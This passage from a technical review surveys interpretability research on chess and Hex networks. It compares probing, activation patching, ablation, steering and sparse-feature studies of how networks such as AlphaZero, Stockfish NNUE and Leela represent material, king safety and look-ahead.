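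Finding material in NNUE is also weaker evidence of unaided learning than finding it in AlphaZero, because NNUE's designers had in effect built in a place for piece values. A shortcut carries a value for each piece on each square almost directly to the output.

The best evidence about king safety comes from positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected these positions by hand and found that the network was better than the hand-written evaluation at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns that could promote, including threats that needed several moves. The hand-written evaluation often overrated immediate attacks on the king by a rook or queen, which the network evaluated more realistically. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety more effectively.

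I find this plausible, but the paper supports it with examples and gives no count. A firmer test would be to collect positions where Stockfish's king-safety term is large, search each one deeply, and measure how often the result agrees with the network.

The network evaluated these threats without any search, even though Stockfish's threats term explains almost none of the network's score. A network can recognise a winning fork without tracking that term's total. The AlphaZero probes showed a similar difference between the results for the term and those for specific threats.

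Pálsson and Björnsson contrast their result with McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaZero's tactical ability comes from learning to predict moves as well as results. NNUE has no policy head, so predicting moves can't be necessary for tactical ability. But NNUE learned to imitate an engine's evaluations after a search, which already include the effect of a fork. Researchers have changed Leela's activations to study a separate question, whether a network looks ahead or recognises a pattern.

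### Chess on smaller boards

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, avoided training on AlphaZero's scale by using smaller boards. They trained one network on a 4×5 board and another on a 6×6 board, both through self-play from random parameters. The first needed 25,000 games and the second 200,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. They also solved the 4×5 game and found that perfect play leads to a draw. The 4×5 network drew almost all of its games, which they took as a sign that it had settled on ideal play.

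They probed for four yes/no concepts: a material advantage, an attack on the enemy queen, an available checkmate, and being in check. Each data set had 250,000 positions with the concept and 250,000 without it. No database of human games exists for these boards, so the positions came from matches between checkpoints, with some random moves mixed in.

On the 4×5 board, a material advantage became readable first, followed by an attack on the queen after roughly 30 rounds of training and a mating threat after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke reasonably attribute this order to the fact that weak players win mostly by accident. A side with more pieces controls more squares and so has more chances to give an accidental checkmate. This fits the suggestion that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety because material was useful earlier.

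In the 6×6 network, probes could detect both a material advantage and a mating threat before training started. The researchers attribute this to the network's larger size and its residual connections, which pass information from the input through to later layers. On this board, a high score for material at the end of training therefore means little unless it is compared with the untrained network's score.

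Being in check never became more than weakly readable in the 4×5 network, even though the network plays its game almost perfectly. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to be more readable because it severely limits the legal moves. They suspect that the different proportion of legal moves on such a small board is responsible.

### Leela as a stand-in for AlphaZero

The closest thing to a replication is Hammersborg and Strümke's *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024), which probed Leela networks with 20 residual blocks, built to the same design as AlphaZero's. In their 2023 preprint, they identify these networks as the T30 family. They took 12 checkpoints, more closely spaced early in training, and tested eight concepts plus a set of random labels. The concepts were the four from the small boards, an attack on one's own queen, doubled pawns for each side,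 and an open file with rooks from both sides.

Hammersborg and Strümke report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for all the concepts. Check was the first to become strongly readable, followed quickly by attacks on either queen. The pawn concepts were clearer in the earlier layers. The text gives no accuracies, so the similarity is judged by comparing plots by eye. The timing is harder to compare because the number of games between Leela checkpoints varied, and they could not match the checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps.

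A different team, using its own code and a separately trained network, got similar results. However, Leela was built to copy AlphaZero, so the agreement shows that the method gives repeatable results, not that other ways of learning chess lead to the same concepts. The study also left out Stockfish's king-safety score and tested material as a yes/no question, which is much cruder than the four material measures in the AlphaZero study. Its list of concepts defines a material advantage as having more pieces than the opponent, which would make two pawns worth more than a queen. The small-board study describes the concept in terms of the pieces' value, so the short definition may be loose wording.

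Hammersborg and Strümke also tried to find out which pieces a network relies on to choose moves. They trained a new network to reproduce a chess network's move probabilities while a second component hid as much of the board as possible. In one mate-in-one puzzle, this component gave low importance to the king about to be mated. It gave the king more importance when the researchers moved it to a more unusual square.

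The researchers' explanation is that a castled king usually stands beside a rook in a familiar arrangement, so the network can guess where the king is. The result applies to the new network, not the original, and they admit that hiding pieces seems to encourage odd encodings. Still, it is a concrete example of how much other pieces reveal about the king in ordinary games, which could affect king-safety probes.

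### Hex: encoding a concept and acting on it

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tests the same concept both in the activations and in the choice of moves, which none of the chess studies above does. The paper uses Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. There are no captures, and the game cannot end in a draw.

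The agent used AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a 9×9 board. Its network had eight layers of 512 neurons, its search used 64 nodes, and it won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, an established Hex program. The researchers tested nine concepts from the Hex literature. The simplest is the bridge, which is two pieces of the same colour that don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces, so a bridge is as good as a finished connection if the player knows how to respond.

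**Is the concept encoded?** Lovering and colleagues generated boards with and without a bridge and trained a linear probe to tell them apart. They then moved every cell to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for all the boards, and trained another probe on the results. The rearranged boards contain as much information as the originals but make no sense as Hex. Only the difference in accuracy between the two probes, which the researchers call selectivity, counts as evidence that the concept is encoded. If the probes get 90% right on real boards and 70% on rearranged ones (invented figures), selectivity is 20 points. The AlphaZero probes lacked this kind of harder baseline.

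To test whether the agent acts on the bridge concept, the researchers placed a bridge at random, linked the pieces on both sides to their edges, and added other pieces to make a valid board. White then plays A. Black wins by playing B and loses otherwise.

The agent did well on both tests for most concepts. Concepts that settle the game at once were clearest in the final layers, and those that help later were clearest in the middle ones. Lovering and colleagues note that this is consistent with chess, where McGrath and colleagues found that the threat of immediate checkmate kept getting easier to read in deeper layers.

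The agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training. Its results improved first with search, then with the policy head alone, and the probe results improved last, although all the measures converged near the end. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first and that the network absorbs it by learning to predict the search's moves. Two ladder concepts, which concern chains running along an edge, were exceptions because probes found them easily.

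The phrase "discovers a concept" may overstate the result. In the bridge test, Black's correct reply completes the chain and ends the game, so a short search can find it from the rules without any idea of a bridge. The earliest sign was in the network, whose policy head gave the correct move a clearly above-average score before ranking it first. The search uses those scores, so the network and the search probably improved together, with the search turning the network's slight preference into a correct move.

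If chess works the same way, AlphaZero could start to defend its king properly during training before a probe can detect king safety in its network. Changes in its play and in its activations may then appear at different points in training, even when they have the same cause.

The agent never fully learned which moves are useless. At the end of training, it still wasted moves in about 25% of the tests for concepts such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. This is probably because its training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one game that the researchers analysed by hand, it preferred a longer win to an immediate one because it rated both above 0.98. AlphaZero's chess training gives no extra reward for a faster win either.

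### A transformer on unfamiliar starting positions

AlphaZero, Leela and the small-board agents all learned from games with standard starting positions, so a probe for a concept might depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) using Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on each side's back row before the game.

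A transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search reaches a rating of 2750 in standard chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. It learned from Stockfish's evaluations and never played against itself.

The six concepts came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 standard positions that experts have labelled. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. Neither material nor king safety was among the six. The researchers took activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 and tried three kinds of probe. The most accurate looked for a direction in the activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. These are its accuracies after training on standard positions:

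| Concept | Tested on standard chess | Tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Accuracy fell for every concept with every probe. Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10–20%, but their results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, or at most 15% of the original accuracy. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

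That conclusion is too strong, because the probe also learned from standard positions and may itself depend on familiar patterns. The new positions also had different annotators. The sample is small too. If a test used 40 positions with a concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Noise alone is unlikely to explain drops in all eighteen cases, but the size of any single drop is unreliable.

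Training the probes only on Chess960 gave even lower accuracy for several concepts. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that the network finds these positions harder to interpret. I would first suspect too little data, since 240 positions are very few for a probe with 1,024 activations to choose from.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. This resembles the late-layer drop for some of Stockfish's terms in AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues present the fall as a drift towards "alien" representations. A simpler explanation, already suggested for AlphaZero, could be that the later layers discard the information or re-encode it.

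The study suggests that concepts can fade in the late layers of a network with a quite different design and training method. It can't show which concepts emerge from self-play, because any human ideas in Stockfish's evaluations could have reached the transformer through its training data. Its Chess960 test would be worth repeating on Leela with a king-safety probe. Kings start on unusual squares in Chess960, so a probe that had only learned to recognise an ordinary castled king would do noticeably worse.

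### The results side by side

Apart from AlphaZero, Stockfish's NNUE is the only network covered here that researchers have tested for king safety as a score. For the others, the closest evidence concerns check and immediate checkmate.

| Network | Learned from | Concepts tested | Material | King safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Self-play | 209, including Stockfish 8's terms | Difference between the sides readable after training; piece values near the conventional ones | Easier to read from about 32,000 steps, when it also gains weight in the regression |
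| Stockfish 14.1's NNUE | Engine evaluations after a search | 13 hand-written terms and some simpler features | Well represented throughout the game; Shapley value 0.412 | Stockfish's formula fits poorly; Shapley value 0.019 |
| 4×5 chess network | Self-play | 4 | First concept to become readable | Score not tested; mating threats readable, check only weakly |
| 6×6 chess network | Self-play | 4 | Readable before training | Score not tested; mating threats readable before training, check during it |
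| Leela (T30) | Self-play | 8 | Similar to AlphaZero, judged from plots | Score not tested; check is the first concept to become strongly readable |
| Hex agent | Self-play | 9 Hex concepts | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | 6 | Not tested | Not tested |

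## Changing a network's internals to see what it uses

The tests so far, including those on Hex, leave the network unchanged, so they can't show whether it uses a concept that a probe can detect. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change some activations, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure the effect on the output.

### Patching and ablation

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used two kinds of intervention on Leela. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Activation patching on this puzzle goes as follows:

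1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Change one detail of the position so that the knight move no longer works. Run the network on this altered position and store its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite the activations of one square with the stored ones. The later layers then compute as normal.
4. Compare the new probability of the knight move with the first.

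If the probability falls, that square at that layer held information that the network used and that differed between the two positions. Repeating this for every square and layer maps where the important information is.

Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. A reduction of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. Log odds are useful here because a fall from 99% to 95% is a large change in the network's computation but looks tiny as a difference in percentages.

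Ablation is simpler. It removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how much worse the network does without it.

Both methods can miss information the network uses. If the network keeps two copies of the same information, removing one may have no effect. Patching also can't detect information that is the same in both positions, so the choice of altered position determines what the experiment can find. Setting activations to zero, or mixing activations from two positions, may also give the later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

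### Choosing the puzzles

The Leela network in this study is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It holds 768 numbers for each square. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. For each position, a head computes a 64×64 table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues first retrained the network slightly to ignore earlier positions in the game. Otherwise, they would have had to invent a history for every altered position. They ran the network without search.

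They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if the large network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met these conditions.

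A program chose the altered positions in a similar way. It tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept changes that ruined the correct move in the large network's evaluation but hardly affected the small network's. This steers the experiment towards differences that a weak network fails to detect.

The selection makes look-ahead easier to find, as intended, but the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually capturing a piece there. The effects are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles.

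### The square of the player's second move

Jenner and colleagues count half-moves, so their "third move" is the player's second, which in the example is the rook move to h4.

In the early layers, only patching the altered square has much effect, since nothing else differs yet. In the late layers, patching the destination of the first move (g6) has the largest effect, because the policy head computes a move's probability from the squares where it starts and ends. In between, at layer 10, patching the destination of the player's second move reduces the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among all the remaining squares in each puzzle averages only 0.55.

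So the network's choice of the knight move depends on information stored at h4, where nothing has happened yet. Information stored at the destination of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that weakening the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### One weight out of 1.5 million

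Information at h4 must reach g6 to affect the first move. When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. They then zeroed just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, the one in L12H12 that lets the first move's destination receive information from the second move's destination. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had much less effect.

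Other heads have weights that resemble the legal moves of a piece. Jenner and colleagues inspected examples and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the player's second move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. They left intact the link from there to the rook's starting square, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond this move, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

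This last comparison is the most convincing part of the study because the harm to the network's play depended on matching the heads to a piece that had not yet reached the square. Damage to any busy square might make the network play worse, but that would not explain why the match mattered.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the player's second move. It scores each square $y$ by comparing its activations $\mathbf{h}_y$ with those at the first move's destination, $\mathbf{h}_{t_1}$:

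$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top}\mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_3$ is the destination of the player's second move, $\mathbf{U}$, $\mathbf{V}$ and $c$ are learned, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then predicts the starting square. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters. The abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the move, while the detailed results give it for the destination square. The figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line, so it isn't a general success rate for predicting Leela's plans.

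In a short appendix, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions with the value head, which evaluates the position, and measured the log odds of a win. The results were similar to those for the policy head, which they had expected because the two heads share the whole body of the network. L12H12 had an average effect of 0.49, about the same as on the policy head and enough to lower a winning probability from 50% to 38%. In these puzzles, information about a future move affects the evaluation as well as the choice of move.

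### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests on the same network to the player's third and fourth moves. His abstract uses the phrase "up to seven moves ahead", which counts both sides' moves, starting with the one about to be played.

Probes became less accurate for more distant moves. For the player's fourth move, accuracy was low but better than with a random network. Patching the destination of the third move affected the first move in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect depended on the sequence of moves. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to and the player's next move went to a different square. It was weakest when the player's next move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern held at different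 points in the line, so Cruz suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for near and distant moves.

Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in those that don't.

Jenner and colleagues had tested only a single line of play. Cruz took 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Disrupting the destination square of the player's second move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if the network compares continuations.

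However, Cruz says that his results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned that a sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach h4. Applying that pattern would also require information about h4, and disrupting that information would also make a rival move more attractive. Probes could read the opponent's replies from the network, but patching didn't show the network using them directly. This is another reason for caution, because an ordinary chess search examines those replies as thoroughly as the player's own moves.

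### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. Using a version of the "logit lens", they switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the policy head. This gave them move probabilities for each layer.

These intermediate policies can play chess, though those from the earliest layers play badly. In a tournament between them, the policy read directly from the input had an Elo rating of 351, the one after layer 10 had 1,082, and the full network had 2,268. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from captures in the early layers to checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, was preferred only in the final output.

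Sometimes the network ranks the correct move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead still works in these positions. The destination of the player's second move has an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe can predict that square with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 moved it out of first place in 29.9% of them, against 5.8% for the strongest other weight in that head. The correct move therefore depended on this route in a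 sizable minority of these puzzles. In the rest, the information may have travelled by another route, or the network's choice may not have depended on it.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that the network drops winning moves because of what they call safety priors, learned preferences for safe play that are sensible in most positions but wrong in these. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 against these preferences. The best setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

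When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training on these positions, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If the positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the solution, so the training objective doesn't explain why it fails to.

The value head shows a similar limit. On average, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning at the start of forgotten puzzles and 75.6% after the correct move. Playing that move therefore changes the evaluation far more than the network's internal look-ahead did.

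### Where the two sides agree

Sandmann and colleagues agree that Leela looks ahead and that information about future moves affects its output. They reproduced the main results of Jenner and colleagues on new puzzles. But they argue that what the network computes doesn't necessarily determine what it plays. Jenner and colleagues couldn't have found this problem because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved, which excluded every case in which another preference determined the move.

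Researchers also disagree about what counts as "search". *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, looks for what chess players call calculation, which means making moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. That is a higher standard than Jenner and colleagues set themselves. They say they don't know what algorithm the network uses and didn't test whether it compares several lines. Cruz's results on rival moves are some evidence that it does, but no study here shows that the network builds a future position and then evaluates it.

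All of these results come from tactical puzzles. Nobody in this exchange has measured how often look-ahead decides Leela's move in a normal game.

### Interventions on two models that imitate recorded games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, intervened on a chess network trained differently from AlphaZero, a language model trained on the text of recorded games. The model received only lists of moves, never a picture of the board, but linear probes could still recover the positions of the pieces. Karvonen then used the probe's directions to erase a piece from the model's internal board, and the model mostly chose moves that were legal on the edited board. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the model uses the information the probe reads.

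He did the same with playing strength. The model had learned to estimate how good the players were, because this helps to predict their next move. Adding a "skill" direction to the activations raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. A test of king safety would need a similar method, using labelled examples to find a direction, then pushing the activations along it to see whether play changes as expected.

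Maia-3, a transformer that learned to imitate human players, takes skill as an input. The user enters an Elo rating and the network predicts the moves of players at that level, with all its parameters unchanged. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. He recorded how much the network's raw score for a given move changed, and summarised the results as an average depth:

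$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\, m_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} m_{\ell}}$$

where $m_{\ell}$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$. If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 7 has 0.2, the average depth is 3.25. If the deeper head's effect grows to 0.8, the depth becomes 4.86, although the shallow head does exactly what it did before.

This is roughly what Litman found. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For similar attacks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55. One head in layer 2 kept about the same effect throughout, while the effect of two deeper heads on the knight attacks grew to four to eight times its original size.

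Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, although longer calculations might be expected to need more depth. The type of tactic mattered more than the length of the line. Litman's measure would count a head as important if it added the same amount to the raw score of every move, even though this wouldn't change the probabilities.

These studies show that interventions on concepts can work in chess networks. Because both models imitate recorded games, the studies don't show which concepts a network learns through self-play.

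### Missing pawns or a calculated attack

Look-ahead makes king safety harder to study, because a network could evaluate a position with an exposed king as worse for two different reasons. It might respond to a static pattern of missing pawns in front of the king and enemy pieces nearby, as Stockfish 8's king-safety term does. Or it might have found a particular attack, such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook check, and respond to the outcome of that attack.

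A probe for Stockfish's king-safety score could succeed whether the network represents how exposed a king is or whether an attack will succeed, since the two tend to go together. The Leela results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Many of the puzzles are mating attacks, L12H12 has its largest effects in lines that end in mate, and disrupting the network's activations at the destination square of a future move lowers the value head's estimate of winning.

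The methods above could separate calculation from static judgement. One test would start with a position where a sacrifice against the king works, and change a distant detail so that the sacrifice fails, leaving the king's shelter and the nearby attackers as they were. Stockfish's king-safety score would stay the same. If the value head's output changed sharply, calculation would account for much of the evaluation. A second test would weaken the shelter in a position where no attack works yet. A lower evaluation would point to a static judgement. Cutting the weight in L12H12 would provide a further check, since it should reduce the effect of the distant change more than the effect of the weaker shelter.

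The answer could differ between networks. AlphaZero's network has no attention heads, so it has no equivalent weight to cut. But it also keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so anyone with access to it could patch it square by square. McGrath and colleagues' positions with a capturable queen suggest that the network takes at least immediate captures into account, although no one has confirmed this by intervening on AlphaZero's network.

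### Steering Leela by Stockfish's king-safety term

Sandmann and colleagues have already pushed Leela's activations along a direction defined by king safety. They did the same for Stockfish 8's other terms, material included. For each term $c$, they first measured how far the network's choice of moves tends to raise it:

$$\Delta c = \sum_{m} \pi(m)\,\left[c(s'_m) - c(s)\right]$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the probability of move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s'_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 70% and improves the player's king safety by 0.10 pawns, while a sacrifice has a probability of 30% and worsens it by 0.30. Then $\Delta c$ is 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.02. If the next layer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, $\Delta c$ rises to +0.06 because the network now gives more weight to the move that improves king safety.

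They then calculated the direction in the activations that raises $\Delta c$ fastest, averaged it over 10,000 positions from computer games, and added or subtracted it on all 64 squares. They classed four terms as safety-related. Steering by the opponent's threats, the player's own threats or the vulnerability of the opponent's king brought the share of solved puzzles to between 91.8% and 92.4% at the best layer. Steering against the fourth term, concern for the player's own king, brought it to 90.9% and helped only in the last layers.

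Part of this effect could come from a preference for certain types of move. A player that gives less weight to king safety will also play more captures, checks and sacrifices, which are usually the solutions to puzzles. To check this, the researchers measured how well each term separates such moves from others, and whether that predicts how well steering works. Steering with three of the safety terms worked clearly better than predicted. Steering with the player's own king safety worked only slightly better, so the evidence that this concept itself matters is weak.

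The experiment also starts from the output, finding whatever change in the activations makes the network prefer moves that protect its king. Such a change would exist even if no part of the network represented king safety, because any network whose moves affect the king's shelter has some internal change that would alter those moves. The researchers also measured puzzle solving, not the network's evaluation. Their result shows that changing Leela's activations can make it play less cautiously. It is still unknown whether the value head uses the king-safety information that a probe can read.

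### A direct test of the value head

None of the studies discussed here shifts an AlphaZero-style network's activations along a probe's direction for material or king safety and measures how the value head's output changes. The experiment is feasible on Leela, whose networks are public.

It would start with a probe for Stockfish's king-safety score at a middle layer. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's list of weights, the change

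$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \delta\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}$$

raises the probe's reading by exactly $\delta$ and is the smallest change that does so. With $\delta = -1$, the activations would indicate that the player's king is one pawn less safe, while the board stays the same. The later layers would then compute a new $v$.

Researchers should test material before king safety, because they can compare the result with the effect of removing a real pawn. They can first remove a pawn from the board and record how much $v$ falls. Then, with the pawn back in place, they can shift the network's activations along the material direction until the material reading drops by one pawn. If $v$ changes by a similar amount in both cases, the method works and the network uses that direction. If the shift barely changes $v$ even for material, a null result for king safety would be only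 weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

The main risk is that the king-safety probe partly detects who is winning. Moving the activations along $\mathbf{w}$ would then change $v$ whether or not the network uses king safety. One remedy is to train probes for $v$ and for material at the same layer and remove from $\mathbf{w}$ the parts that overlap with them. Any remaining effect on $v$ would be stronger evidence that the network uses king safety.

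The other danger is pushing activations outside the range that the network produces in real positions. The later layers have only worked with activations in that range, so their output may be arbitrary outside it. Sandmann and colleagues scaled each push to the typical size of the activations at that layer. Their best setting used a push half as long as a typical activation vector. At right angles to the original activations, a push of that size turns them by a large angle, about 27 degrees, and the largest push they tried, one and a half times as long as a typical vector, would turn them by 56. The researchers tested 50 random directions under the same procedure and showed that disturbing the activations that much doesn't usually help. But a random direction may miss everything the network uses, so directions from unrelated chess concepts are a stricter comparison.

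Subtracting a direction from the activations in AlphaZero's network could also create values that no position produces, because the ReLU step in each block keeps activations from going negative. It is safer to take king-safety readings from two real positions and change the first position's activations only until its reading matches the second's. The resulting combination of activations may still be unnatural, so experimenters should start with small changes, check that the effect grows steadily as the changes get larger, and confirm that the policy head still gives sensible moves high probabilities.

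A final check is to compare positions with and without queens. If the direction represents king safety, the same push should change $v$ a lot in middlegames with queens and much less in endgames without them. Pushing along a direction that only represents "this side is losing" should lower $v$ in both.

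## Concepts found without human labels, and taught to grandmasters

Each test so far began with a concept that people had already defined, so it couldn't discover others. Other methods search the activations for recurring patterns, which people then try to interpret.

### Thirty-six factors per block

McGrath and colleagues took a first step in this direction with non-negative matrix factorisation. For each residual block, they put the activations from many positions into a large table $\mathbf{Z}^{l}$, which has one row for each square of each position and 256 columns. They then looked for two smaller tables whose product comes as close to it as possible:

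$$\min_{\mathbf{\Omega},\,\mathbf{F}\,\geq\,0}\ \lVert \mathbf{Z}^{l} - \mathbf{\Omega}\mathbf{F} \rVert^2$$

The table $\mathbf{F}$ holds 36 patterns, called factors, and $\mathbf{\Omega}$ records how strongly each factor is present on each square. If a square had only three activations, (2, 4, 1), they would equal two copies of the factor (1, 2, 0) plus one copy of (0, 0, 1).

Because neither table may contain negative numbers, factors cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The constraint also suits AlphaZero because the ReLU step leaves no negative activations. To interpret a factor, the researchers can shade the 64 squares of a position by the factor's strength on each one and compare the shading with the pieces.

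Some factors were recognisable, marking squares that pieces can move to or tracking the number of pieces attacking a square. The method had no information about moves or attacks, so these patterns came from the network. Stockfish 8's king-safety score also uses a count of attackers. But the factor counts attackers across the whole board, and a king-safety score would still have to pick out the squares near the king and weigh the attackers against the king's shelter.

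Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. They could be chess ideas that people don't have, or they could be blends of several familiar ones. The method has only 36 factors for 256 activations, so it has to merge patterns whenever a block computes more than 36 of them. A blend of pins, open files and pawn chains would look meaningless on a board.

### Sparse features in Leela

A newer approach allows far more patterns than activations, but only a few patterns can be active at once. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. The researchers trained more readable replacements for the attention and the MLP in every layer.

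The replacement for an MLP, called a transcoder, works in two steps:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{Top-}K(\mathbf{W}_E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the MLP's input for one square. The first step calculates 16,384 numbers from it, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step uses those 30 to approximate the MLP's output $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$. Each of the 16,384 entries is a feature, which researchers hope stands for a single idea.

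The replacement for attention also has 16,384 features per layer. Each feature collects a single number from other squares, so a researcher can see where its information came from. For example, one feature carries information from a bishop's square to another square, indicating that the bishop controls it.

Lin and colleagues trained the replacements on 12.5 million positions (800 million squares) from human games on Lichess. The replacements account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of the parts they imitate. A sizable share remains unexplained in some layers, so the features describe the network only partially.

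To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed its meaning and wrote a rule for it. They then measured precision, the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active. These are some of the features that concern captures, attacks on a king and the predicted result:

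| What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A queen that can be exchanged for the enemy queen | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A rook or queen that its owner will lose because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square next to the enemy king where the player's queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
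| A square where an enemy rook or queen may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

Squares where a queen threatens mate are rare, so a precision of 67% is far higher than a random feature would reach. The recall of 10% means that this feature misses nine out of ten such squares. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network may divide an idea like this among several narrower features, each covering only some of the cases. That is reasonable, but recall would also be low if the network missed many of the threats.

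The last row concerns the expected result of the game rather than the value of a piece. Lin and colleagues list no feature for material balance or overall king safety. They list only a selection, so such features may exist, but the listed ones are closer to the individual facts that go into a judgement of king safety.

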